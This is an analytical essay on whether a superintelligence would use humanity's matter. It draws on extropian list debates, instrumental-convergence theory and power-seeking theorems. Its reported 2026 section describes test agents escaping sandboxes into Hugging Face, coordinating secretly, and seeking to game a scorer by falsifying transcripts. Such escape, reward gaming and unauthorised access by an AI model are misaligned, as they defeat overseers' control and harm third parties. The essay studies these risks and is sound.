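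Osborn moves too quickly from needing feedback from the world to needing other minds. A physics experiment also provides feedback, and it can show that a theory is wrong as firmly as another person can. He also admitted that designers could remove the need for company, though he didn't think the resulting machine would be conscious or alive. But a machine doesn't have to be conscious or alive to consume a planet, and Osborn himself worried about this. He thought the real danger lay in a transition period, when people have built something very clever and strongly motivated that is not yet conscious, and must persuade it that becoming conscious is in its own interest.

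Yudkowsky rejected Osborn's whole case the next day. He denied that cooperation is inherently efficient, arguing that two minds that are even remotely similar will duplicate some of each other's work. He saw the need for relationships as a quirk of evolved minds. He also argued that minds in general, unlike human minds, do not need an external environment. Any mind and its surroundings can run as one self-contained simulation, he wrote, and a mind that observes itself can supply its own input of any complexity.

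His point about duplication is strongest against similar minds. A defender of diversity can reply that the less two minds resemble each other, the less work they repeat. As Hanson had pointed out to Clemmensen in 1996, the simulation can keep a mind busy indefinitely, but it cannot provide any information about the outside world that nobody put into it. Neither point shows that human minds would be the useful ones.

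On 1 August den Otter put a number on the value of peers to a superintelligence. He started at zero, because a superintelligence could solve its own problems and make its own company. He then lowered the value to about minus one, because peers might have goals that include destroying it and would use resources it could have used itself. He replied to More's remark about omnipotence that "very powerful" was enough, and wrote that cooperation is by definition for the weak and limited.

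If other superintelligences are dangerous because their goals may differ, a mind that the superintelligence creates for company is dangerous for the same reason. The superintelligence can make the new mind safe by fixing its goals, but the companion is then less independent than the one it was supposed to replace. The superintelligence may not be able to have minds that are both fully under its control and as different from it as strangers are. Human beings are in one respect safer company, because they think differently but are far too weak to be its peers unless somebody upgrades them. Den Otter's minus one therefore applies to people only insofar as they could become superintelligent or build something that is.

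### Are other minds a danger?

Den Otter had already raised this worry in August 1998, when he wrote that more "outside" diversity means a greater risk of attack, possibly a fatal one, so a superintelligence would be safest as the only intelligent being in the universe.

McCluskey, a subscriber who thought the first superintelligence would be slower than the best humans, gave three replies. First, trying to conquer the world is very risky, because it unites billions of minds against the attacker while new inventions with untested military uses keep appearing. Second, the superintelligence has no quick way to rule out the existence of distant civilisations that exterminate malevolent superintelligences. Third, if it were as powerful as den Otter supposed, it could protect itself by hindering other people's technology without killing them.

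Den Otter answered that the superintelligence would not have time to be gentle because its rivals would be close behind, and that destroying is easier than subduing. Six days after his first reply, McCluskey said he could not see how destroying much of civilisation would be easier than sabotaging a few key machines or programs in research laboratories. He also asked how rivals would catch up with the superintelligence if it thought thousands of times faster than they did.

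McCluskey wins this point on den Otter's own assumptions. A superintelligence that only wants to be safe, and is strong enough to kill everyone, could probably keep itself safe without killing them. But his reply covers only killing to remove a threat, and a superintelligence that had made people harmless could still want their planet.

In June 1999, a few weeks before Hughes asked his question, Raymond Van De Walker was discussing enhanced humans with the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg. Sandberg thought that different kinds of human being would do better to specialise and trade than to exterminate one another, and that greater diversity would benefit everyone. Van De Walker, however, cited a result that the ecologists MacArthur and Levins published in 1967 about two species that live on the same kinds of resource. If the environment could support K₁ of the stronger species and K₂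 of the weaker, then the further K₂/K₁ falls below one, the more the weaker species has to differ from the stronger to survive alongside it. Van De Walker concluded that ordinary humans, who would be at a severe disadvantage to enhanced ones, would die out unless something else intervened.

In this model, being different helps a species only if it consumes different resources. A lizard can live beside a stronger competitor if it eats different insects, but having unusual genes doesn't help if both eat the same ones. Humans differ from a superintelligence in many ways, but they need matter and energy, and Van De Walker thought competition would ultimately be over these. The comparison is limited because the model describes populations that breed until their resources run out, whereas a single agent could decide to take less.

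### One optimum or many competitors

Leitl had his own reasons for thinking that the future would be diverse without us. In a message to him in late 1998, Yudkowsky took him to be assuming that there would be many entities with conflicting goals, that some would try to destroy or consume others, and that evolution would nearly always produce sturdier designs than an intelligent designer could. Leitl thought a civilisation of identical copies would be very unstable, because a single mutant could spread through it like a brush fire. He remarked that humanity had not turned into identical copies of Yudkowsky, and he saw no reason why a virtual ecology would.

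Yudkowsky believed at the time that morality was objective, and that goals converge at high intelligence just as accurate pictures of the truth do. He also had an argument for convergence that did not depend on morality. If there are two mutually exclusive ways to get computing power, such as expanding at the speed of light and diving into a black hole, he argued, they are unlikely to yield about the same amount, so every superintelligence will choose the better one. Mutants did not worry him, because he expected the complexity of their attacks to grow only logarithmically with the available computing power, and the necessary defences to grow no faster. He acknowledged that Leitl might expect a contest like the one between parasites and immune systems to reward difference itself.

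That last possibility gives an agent a practical reason to want variety even if it doesn't value variety for its own sake. When one attack can bring down everything built to the same design, running several designs is safer. But a superintelligence could get this variety by building different machines itself, and it would have no particular reason to include human beings.

Neither man's forecast helps Hughes's argument much. If all superintelligences converge on one course of action, people survive only if that course spares them, and being the last unusual minds left would not make human minds valuable to anyone. If many superintelligences compete, one that spares people may have neighbours that do not, and it risks losing ground to them each time it leaves usable matter alone. Hughes would have to persuade all of them, or one strong enough to restrain the rest.

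### What each side left unargued

Hughes gave no reason why a superintelligence would care about the benefits he had in mind. His readers might care about them, but den Otter and Yudkowsky had been disputing all week whether a machine would. He also didn't explain why uniqueness should matter. Every heap of gravel has a unique arrangement, and builders still use it to make concrete.

Yudkowsky made a related objection in September 2002, when a subscriber proposed that the Extropy Institute declare diversity desirable. He replied that difference for its own sake is rarely rational, and asked how differences of race or body type could affect cognition. He was talking about human groups, but one could similarly ask Hughes which differences between people and whatever would replace them would affect what the superintelligence thinks or does.

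Leitl gave no evidence that rearranged atoms would produce more diversity. They could certainly compute more, but a computer that runs one calculation a billion times contains less variety than a village. He needed a process that keeps generating new variety, and would presumably have proposed evolution inside the machine. He also needed a way to compare the products of that process with people. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether c is larger or smaller than h, or by how much.

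In the surviving lines, neither Leitl nor Hughes mentions copying people before taking them apart, although a year earlier, on the same list, Clemmensen had described a diversity-loving superintelligence that did this. Copying would free the atoms Leitl wanted to use and keep the informational structure Hughes wanted to save. Hughes might not have minded, since on 23 July he applauded a message from den Otter that recommended uploading. But the diversity argument would then support only keeping a record of us or running us on a computer, and the superintelligence could still use our bodies and the planet.

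### The discussion of January 2026

Four members of the old list debated the future of AI online in January 2026: More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, who wrote the movement's statement on the arts. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose reporter considers himself a transhumanist, Yudkowsky repeated his point about atoms and said he expects a superintelligence built with today's opaque methods to cause human extinction. He also favours a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

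More emphasized the opposite risk, that without advanced AI everyone now alive will die of ageing. In 1999 he had favoured improving human minds over building independent superintelligences, because he wanted to become something better rather than be replaced by it. When the idea of merging with AI or using it to enhance human minds came up again in 2026, Yudkowsky was sceptical.

In Mindplex's account, nobody defends the diversity argument. Vita-More came nearest when she told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The reporter suggested that misalignment may be one of the things that drive progress. But these four people are about equally powerful, and none of them could use the others as raw material, so their friendly disagreement is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would treat people whose goals differed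 from its own.

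## Would an agent with almost any goal want more resources?

Hughes and Leitl disagreed about diversity, but neither questioned that a superintelligence would want more matter to compute with. Premise 2 of the resource argument is the similar claim that more matter and energy would serve the agent's goal. Yudkowsky had conceded to den Otter that survival and power help with most goals, but only in passing, in a dispute about selfishness.

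Eight years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued for the idea in full in *The Basic AI Drives*. He wanted to show that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm unless its designers took great care. A machine can pursue its goal better if it understands and improves its own workings. As it improves, Omohundro argued, it will act more and more like the rational agent of economics textbooks, which has a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) and picks the action it expects to score highest. Almost any such machine will protect its utility function from change, protect itself from damage, and try to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

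Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with much else they want, but nobody says they have a drive to file. Under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, many agents are likely to pursue survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and resources because these would be useful for a wide range of final goals.

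Resources need a separate argument, because people with enough to live on often gather more for social reasons, such as status, that a superintelligence without rivals would lack. Bostrom gives two other reasons why it might want more than the computing power needed to run its own mind. First, mature technology would let it turn almost any matter or energy into something it can use, such as faster computers, backup copies or defences. Second, getting more would take very little effort, because a probe that can copy itself needs only one successful launch to spread through much of the observable universe. The agent would then expand even if each new star system helped it only slightly.

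Impatience might not stop the agent from gathering more resources either. Suppose it discounts future benefits at a steady rate. The resources a probe could collect a hundred million years from now are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources needed to launch the probe then. The discount shrinks both by roughly the same factor, so an agent that finds one more probe worth launching now will probably find another worth launching then.

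### Goals that look limited

Some goals seem to require few resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to preserve a painting it already has for a thousand years would have no use for a second one.

The machine ranks its plans by the probability that the painting survives. In an invented example, a locked room gives the painting a 90% chance, a deep vault 99%, and a vault with a system for deflecting asteroids 99.9%. Each step removes nine tenths of the remaining risk and uses far more material than the one before. The third plan adds less than one percentage point, but a machine that loses nothing by using material will choose it and then look for a fourth. Although its goal requires only one painting, it can always become a little more certain of reaching that goal. Bostrom's machine keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips for the same reason. By the same reasoning, he argues that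 an agent that cares only about its home planet would still collect matter from the rest of the universe to defend the planet and to calculate how best to use it.

A small change to the goal can stop the machine from seeking ever more resources. If it loses a fraction of a point for every tonne it uses, it stops when using more would lose more points than it gained. The designers could also tell it to accept any plan that gives the painting at least a 99% chance of staying safe, which economists call satisficing. The vault would then be enough, but so would building a second machine to make the painting as safe as possible, regardless of the resources used, and that machine would seek ever more of them.

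An agent with an urgent goal also has little time to gather resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to develop new technology or use your atoms as raw material, you would have to wait longer for the milk. He also mentions an agent that has no use for resources because it wants only to end its own existence and can do so at once.

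So premise 2 is true of open-ended goals, and of limited goals that the agent can always become a little more certain of achieving, provided nothing in the goal counts against using more resources. It is false of many goals that people might give a machine. But a designer who wants a machine to stop has to set the right limit and make sure it also covers any other machines that machine might build.

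### An agent that doesn't care about one region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a mathematical model of a universe in which an agent has no interest in what happens in one inhabited place, which is almost exactly the case that matters for people. They were partly replying to the claim, made by Clemmensen among others, that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They compare a superintelligence to a strong chess program. You can predict that the program will beat you, even though you would have to play as well as it does to predict its next move.

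Their universe consists of n regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Some actions use resources up and others produce more. Anything that makes new actions possible counts as a resource, including a technology. When the agent stops, its score is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region:

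U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent follows the possible plan with the highest score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same value. Suppose it is indifferent to the inhabited region, H. What happens in H then doesn't directly affect the score, so one might expect the agent to leave H alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent often won't leave a region H alone. They use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in a region that gives back all the resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Their first theorem covers an agent that has an optimal plan. If some cheap lunch in H needs only resources that this plan leaves idle, at least one optimal plan takes resources from H. This is a weak result, since another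 optimal plan may leave H alone.

The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without using anything from H. If a cheap lunch in H would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, then every optimal plan takes resources from H. This is because a plan that takes nothing from H scores at most u elsewhere, and the agent values H the same whatever happens there, so the plan that uses H scores more in total.

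In the third theorem, the agent cares a little about H. If the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the values the agent gives to the best and worst states of H, every optimal plan still takes resources from H. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the mathematics is not difficult and that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. The theorems are useful because they make the conditions explicit.

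A toy version called the Bit Universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently destroys the bit and gives one unit of energy, and it can use one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose there are two regions, W and H, with eight bits each. W, the workshop, starts with all 0s, and the agent gets a point for every 1 in W at the end. The bits in H form a pattern that its inhabitants like.

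If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn four of W's bits for the energy to change the other four, and it scores 4. If it burns all eight bits in H, it can change every bit in W and score 8. The table gives this case and four variations. The transport costs and the bonus are additions to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's rules.

| Case | Best score leaving H alone | Best score using H | What the agent does |
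|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is indifferent to H | 4 | 8 | Burns all of H |
| Half the energy from H is lost on the way | 4 | 6 | Burns all of H |
| Fetching one unit of energy from H uses up two | 4 | 3 | Leaves H alone |
| The agent gets 5 extra points if H keeps its pattern | 9 | 8 | Leaves H alone |
| A third region, which the agent does not care about either, has eight bits to burn | 8 | 8 | Either |

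In the last three cases, the agent would gain nothing overall by using H. In the first of these, it would lose more than it gained. In the second, it values H intact more than what it would gain by burning it. In the third, it can get everything it needs elsewhere, so it has no reason either to burn H or to spare it.

People often rely on the last reason when they argue that a superintelligence would ignore us because space contains so much more matter and energy. The physicist Frank Tipler made this argument, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take resources from both space and Earth. They say anyone who thinks it would stop at space has to show that stripping the Earth's biosphere would use more resources than it yields, which they find implausible. Their reply works if the agent can always use more. If the last case had a second workshop with eight 0s, the agent would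 score 12 by sparing H and 16 by burning it. But if the agent had only eight 0s to change, having enough resources elsewhere would remove its reason to burn H.

### When the agent does care

An agent that cares about H may still change it. Suppose it gets points for 1s in H as well as in W. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that it will then change essentially every bit in H into a 1 or burn it, leaving at most one 0. The inhabitants lose their pattern either way, unless they also prefer 1s.

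Leitl answered Hughes that a superintelligence which valued diversity would rearrange people to get more of it. This argument has the same structure. In the toy universe, people are safe only from an agent that gives a bonus for something close to their present pattern, and only if the bonus exceeds what the agent could gain by using them. The diversity argument therefore has to show that a superintelligence would want the diversity human beings have now, not just diversity in general.

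The paper discusses several of its model's limits. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real machine could do in a complicated world. The paper argues that a powerful machine that only approximates this would probably strip the same region of its resources if it could work out how, but the model does not show how powerful the machine would have to be. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model handles its survival and self-improvement only crudely and treats other agents as predictable parts of the environment. Because the score depends only on the final state, the model excludes goals where speed matters, such as fetching the milk. Most of these limits concern the step from an ideal agent to a real machine, so they matter less for a superintelligence, which would be closer to the ideal.

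### What counts as most goals?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares work out what an agent with a particular utility function does, but they do not say what share of all possible goals would lead an agent to gather resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about the closely related question of how many goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open.

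They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns from rewards. The world has a finite number of states, and each of the agent's actions moves the world from one state to another, sometimes with chance affecting which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy does better.

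Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s, γ) is the most reward, after discounting, that the agent could collect from s onward. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The fraction in front turns a long-run total into something like an average per step, and E is the average over all the reward functions under consideration.

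Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, because that is the average reward there. A junction from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Suppose an agent can go left to A, or right to a junction where it can choose B or C, and is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three places. A gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent should go left in two cases and right in four.

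The proof by Turner and colleagues does not depend on particular numbers. If a reward function makes it better to go left, swapping the rewards of A and B makes it better to go right. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. Because going right can also lead to C, a majority favour right in cases like the one above. The argument works whenever one path offers a copy of everything the other does, and perhaps more.

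In the theorems, "most reward functions" means most of the versions you get by shuffling one function's rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each version has one vote. It does not mean most of the goals engineers would choose. If engineers want the agent to end up at A, they can put the reward there, and the agent will go left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

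"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies a version of the argument to Pac-Man, ignoring the usual scoring. A player who walks into a ghost enters a single final "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of distributing rewards among those states make it best to stay alive, at least for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. Being switched off also leaves an agent with fewer states it can reach, so most ways of distributing rewards favour avoiding that too.

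By the same method of counting, very few goals would favour sparing people. A capable enough agent could arrange the Earth's atoms in a vast number of ways, and people would survive in only a tiny fraction of them. But the method gives a goal about human health no more weight than one that assigns the same rewards to random heaps of matter, even though nobody would build a machine to produce a particular heap. For the theorems to show how likely a machine is to seek power, its goal would have to be equally likely to be any of the shuffled ones.

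### Power is not always worth the trip

An action that leads to less power can also be the best choice for most reward functions. In an example from Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north is the best choice for only a third of reward functions and northeast for two thirds. The northern state is like a junction from which the agent can reach three towns, two of which it could reach sooner by going northeast. Going north offers more choice, but it is worth doing only if the third town is the best.

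An agent might reject a large gain in resources because it could reach its goal faster without them. This objection applies to a superintelligence too, but it is weakest for goals with no natural end. A machine that wants as many digits of pi as possible has an enormous amount of time to make up whatever progress it loses by stopping to build more computers.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their theorems do not prove this, or that an agent would take matter from people. They say that nobody yet understands formally when or why seeking power in their sense would take power away from others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to the resource argument with a model in which an agent takes resources from a place where people could live, but they do not estimate how common such agents are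 among all possible ones.

### Having resources and going after them

Gallow's main objection is that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would try to get. An agent may have no good reason to pursue a resource that would be useful to it. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

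Some people reply that gathering resources would cost a superintelligence much less than it costs us. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so saying the costs would be low already assumes something about what the agent wants. But some costs do not depend on what an agent wants. No agent can spend the same unit of energy twice, and that kind of cost can fall as technology improves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares deal with it by considering only actions that replace whatever resources they use. Other costs, such as delay or a dislike of the action itself, do depend on the agent's goal. Gallow therefore gives a reason to think that fewer goals meet the conditions of their second theorem, but does not show that the theorem is wrong.

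He then asks what we could predict about a superintelligence, Sia, if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents a desire as a function that assigns a number to every possible world. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each, so the thesis has to be about probability. If Sia has n options, is her chance of choosing the one that gets her more resources greater than 1 in n?

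Gallow concludes that random desires make some choices more likely. Sia would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve her own desires, and to keep more choices available for later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources. He thinks the thesis contains some truth, but that this truth gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

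One problem with this is that people gather resources mainly to use them later, so a single decision after which nothing else happens can't show what resources are worth. Gallow does find a bias towards having more choices later, but he insists that this is not the same as a bias towards resources, although the two may overlap. For humans they often differ, since a warehouse of scrap iron gives most of us very few new options, but they would overlap much more for an agent that could turn the iron into almost anything.

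Random desires are also a strange model of a machine's goals. A function that assigns a random number to every possible world would usually be far too complicated for anyone to write down. The online article *Instrumental convergence* instead defines a convergent strategy as one that works for most goals with a compact description. "Make as many paperclips as possible", "calculate pi" and "cure cancer" are all compact. Goals like these often specify how much of something the agent should produce, and the agent can usually produce more with more resources. But "fetch the milk quickly" is compact too, so counting only compact goals doesn't settle whether most goals call for more resources either.

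Random desires would not make people much safer. An agent with random preferences about every detail of the world would almost always care how the inhabited region was arranged, and it would be very unlikely to like the present arrangement best. If it could rearrange the region without giving up much else it wanted, it would probably do so, for the same reason that the agent in the Bit Universe changes H into 1s.

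Other philosophers question how much the formal results can predict. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines attempts to turn the idea into mathematics, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds his own decision-theoretic framework and concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth". He warns that the claim may not help us predict much, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

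Whether a laboratory or an army gives you more power depends on whether you want to cure a disease or conquer a country. This problem largely disappears for an agent that can have both, because an agent that takes everything can still do whatever it could have done with only a part, apart from the resources and time it spends taking the rest. Tarsney's warning therefore matters most for machines of middling ability, which have to choose among limited opportunities. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would face fewer such choices.

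A further objection is that these arguments may not apply to the machines people actually build. Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies, and they note that the policies machines learn for complicated tasks are rarely optimal, even when they are better than any human's. Gallow also mentions, though he sets it aside, that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else. If so, we learn little about which goal it will have by counting all possible goals. It may still want resources for the task, but evidence about that has to come from real systems.

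### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence so far comes from an accident in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were working under reduced safeguards and that a highly capable internal research model was mainly responsible.

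METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what drove the agents. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

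Each agent had the narrow task of breaking into a piece of test software through one specified weakness and bringing back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. Many were looking for a way to cheat.

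Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not simply hand it in, because they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent several days looking for ways round this check, such as falsifying the transcripts, and hoped to learn how the scorer worked from data on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 already established on the message board.

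According to METR, the agents seem to have been trying to understand the scorer more than to steal answers. Access to another company's computers was several steps removed from their instructions. They sought it to learn about the scorer so that they could get round its check and pass the test, and none of them needed to value access for its own sake.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. They carried out a large attack because they were not sure those flags would count. Bostrom's paperclip machine likewise uses extra resources to become more certain that it has met a limited goal.

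The coordinator that METR calls PHASEONE[big] sought a route from Hugging Face's computers to those running the test, so that it could replace its impossible target with an easier one. Other agents looked for a connection and found none. The coordinator then seemed to abandon the attack, as one would expect if it had sought access only as a means. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so METR could not rule out that it had finished or run out of its budget.

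Usefulness was only one of the agents' motives for joining the attack. METR found that they joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. These cases fit Yudkowsky's 1999 argument that an agent need not survive or hold power itself if others can serve its goal, but simple helpfulness would also explain them. At least one agent stayed out after concluding that another agent's work was malicious, according to a passage from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that a reader quoted in a comment on an online copy.

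METR's evidence has weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and they describe those systems as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove information that was not public, though METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it notes otherwise. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it, and it did not run a controlled experiment. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had started, and METR looked only at agents that had used the message board. We therefore can't infer from its findings how often such systems would take unauthorised access in general.

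The incident makes it harder to say that only ideal agents in mathematical models take resources nobody offered them. Trained systems did so for a limited task, and some kept going even though they knew they had not been authorised to. They took access, computing power and information, which they could use with the technology they had. The resource argument depends on an agent that can turn matter in general into something useful, which these systems could not do.

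The agents were also easy to stop. Many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, shut down at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and at least two decided to wait until the service came back.

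## How much would a superintelligence gain by using us, and what would sparing us cost?

An agent that could turn any matter into something useful would get very little from human bodies. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and at an average of 60 kg each, counting children, they weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kg. Roughly 18% of that is carbon, probably the element a builder of molecular machines would want most. The carbon from everyone alive would make a diamond cube about 300 metres on a side, which is less carbon than coal miners dig up every week.

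Bodies are poor fuel too. Burning the fat and protein in one person would release about 700 million joules. For all of humanity, the total would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ J, which is as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about half a minute. A living person runs on about 100 watts and humanity on about 8 × 10¹¹ W, while the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ W.

The human habitat is worth far more. To find the share of sunlight that the Earth intercepts, treat the planet as a disc of radius R (about 6,370 km) at a distance d from the Sun (about 150 million km). By the time sunlight has travelled that far, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the disc covers πR² of it. The share is

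πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion.

| What the agent could take | Amount | As a share of something larger |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 5 × 10¹¹ kg | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Earth's mass |
| The power that human bodies run on | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| The Earth itself | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | 1/450 of the mass of the planets, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's |

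### Bradbury's argument

In a July 1999 reply to Leitl, Bradbury used numbers like these to explain why a superintelligence would hardly bother to re-engineer people. He argued that any strategy yields diminishing returns as an agent pushes it to its limit.

First, the agent takes apart one planet and uses the material to collect all the Sun's light. Bradbury estimated that this would multiply its power by about 10¹³, starting from "earth-power output". The figure is right if he meant the power that people use. Humanity used about 1.3 × 10¹³ W in 1999 and uses about 2 × 10¹³ W now, and the Sun's output is 2 to 3 × 10¹³ times as large. But the Sun's output is only about 2 × 10⁹ times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

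The difference between these baselines matters to people. An agent that began with an industry the size of ours could stay on Earth and multiply its power nearly 9,000 times by taking all the sunlight that falls here. Bradbury treats the whole increase as one jump, and so overlooks this stage, which would be the most likely to kill everybody.

He also doesn't say which planet the agent would dismantle, and it needn't be ours. Mercury is the smallest planet, but spreading it over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit would still provide more than a kilogram of material per square metre, which is probably plenty for a thin solar collector.

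Second, the agent builds better computers. Bradbury expected nanotechnology to provide 10⁵ times as many instructions per second in a thousandth of the volume, making computers 10⁸ times denser in computing power. A few months later, Sandberg (1999) reviewed the physical limits in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. Ordinary circuits then switched in about a nanosecond, and he thought molecular machines would start to break their own chemical bonds above about 10¹⁵ switches a second. By those figures, speed could increase about 10⁶ times, so Bradbury's 10⁵ is within the limit.

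Bradbury then multiplied 10¹³ by 10⁸ to get a total gain of 10²¹. This step is harder to justify, because the first factor is a gain in power and the second is a gain in computing per unit of volume. Packing a computer into a smaller space doesn't let it do more computing per joule, and as Sandberg points out, it makes the heat harder to remove. The total would reach 10²¹ only if the new computers also did 10⁸ times as much per joule. But Bradbury's conclusion doesn't depend on the total, because people would be a tiny part of the available matter and energy even if the computers were no better than ours.

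Third, the agent dismantles most of the other planets. Bradbury thought this might multiply its computing by only another factor of three or four. In his design, the innermost shell of computers runs on sunlight, and each further shell runs on the cooler waste heat of the one inside it, which yields less useful work.

His third step also gives a rough value for the Earth's matter. If the extra computing were proportional to mass, the Earth would add about half a per cent to what the agent had after its first planet. The true figure might be lower, because later shells add less than earlier ones, or higher, because Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. Either way, the agent would give up a much larger share of its resources by sparing the Earth's matter than by letting sunlight reach it.

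Bradbury noted that more matter would also provide more long-term memory, but he doubted that an agent would need it. He asked for a rational purpose for remembering so many details irrelevant to survival. A machine whose goal is to calculate and store as many digits of pi as possible would have such a purpose.

Bradbury thought the greater danger to the Earth was that it would block the machine's laser signals, but the signals would need only a tiny detour to avoid it. Suppose two computers are on opposite sides of the Earth, each as far from it as the Sun is. A beam that just clears the planet travels about 270 metres further than a straight one, which adds less than a millionth of a second to a trip of nearly 17 minutes. The detour matters more for computers close to the Earth, and a large machine might have many beams to redirect, so Bradbury was right not to promise that the Earth would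 survive.

### Why a small cost may still be too much

Bradbury shows that an agent would gain little by using people, but an agent indifferent to them has no reason to give up even a little. Yudkowsky made this reply in 2024 to people who thought a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An agent that enclosed the Sun in collectors would have to leave a gap to let light through to the Earth, and would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77.18, and he wouldn't give you that money just because he is rich.

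Readers objected that Arnault has given many millions to charity, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. But he chose the causes he gave to, and although he can easily afford to give you $77, he would have to want to. Yudkowsky argued that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things costing $77 each, he would run out of money long before he got to any particular one.

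Yudkowsky added that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. All human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. So he thinks the abundance of resources in space does very little to protect us, whether the AI cares about us or not.

Soares and Benson-Tilsen had argued that an agent can take resources from both space and the Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares applied this point to the energy in living things. He recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, but warned that he hadn't checked the figure for years.

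That is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² J, as much energy as sunlight brings to the land in about eight days. The whole planet receives that much from the Sun in about 32 hours, so burning every living thing would save an agent little more than a day of collecting all that sunlight.

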